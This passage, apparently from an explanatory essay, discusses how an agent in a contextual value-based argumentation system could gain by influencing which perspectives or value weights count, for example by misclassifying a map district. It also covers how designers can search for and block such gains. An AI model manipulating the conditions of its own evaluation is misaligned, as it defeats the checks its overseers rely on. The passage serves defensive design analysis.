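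An agent can make the same move in a contextual value system if it can influence which values count as relevant. Sadowski and Chudziak allow some perspectives to be mandatory, such as reviews that an institution always holds. Making performance mandatory would block the team in this example. They prove that, with mandatory perspectives, deciding whether some selection gets a given argument accepted is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because three perspectives allow only eight selections and ten allow only 1,024, so an agent could try them all. The paper consists of proofs and this one example, with no trained agents.

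Designers can run the same search to find where an agent could gain by changing the condition. In later work, Sadowski and Chudziak separate arguments that are acceptable in every context, or in none, from those whose acceptance depends on the context. For routes, designers can check whether the same one is best under every set of weights the agent might bring about. At J, the best route depends on how the district is classified, so designers need to protect the map. If the bypass were better on both time and fuel, and the car compared both routes under the same weights, the car couldn't lose by misreading the density or gain by altering it.
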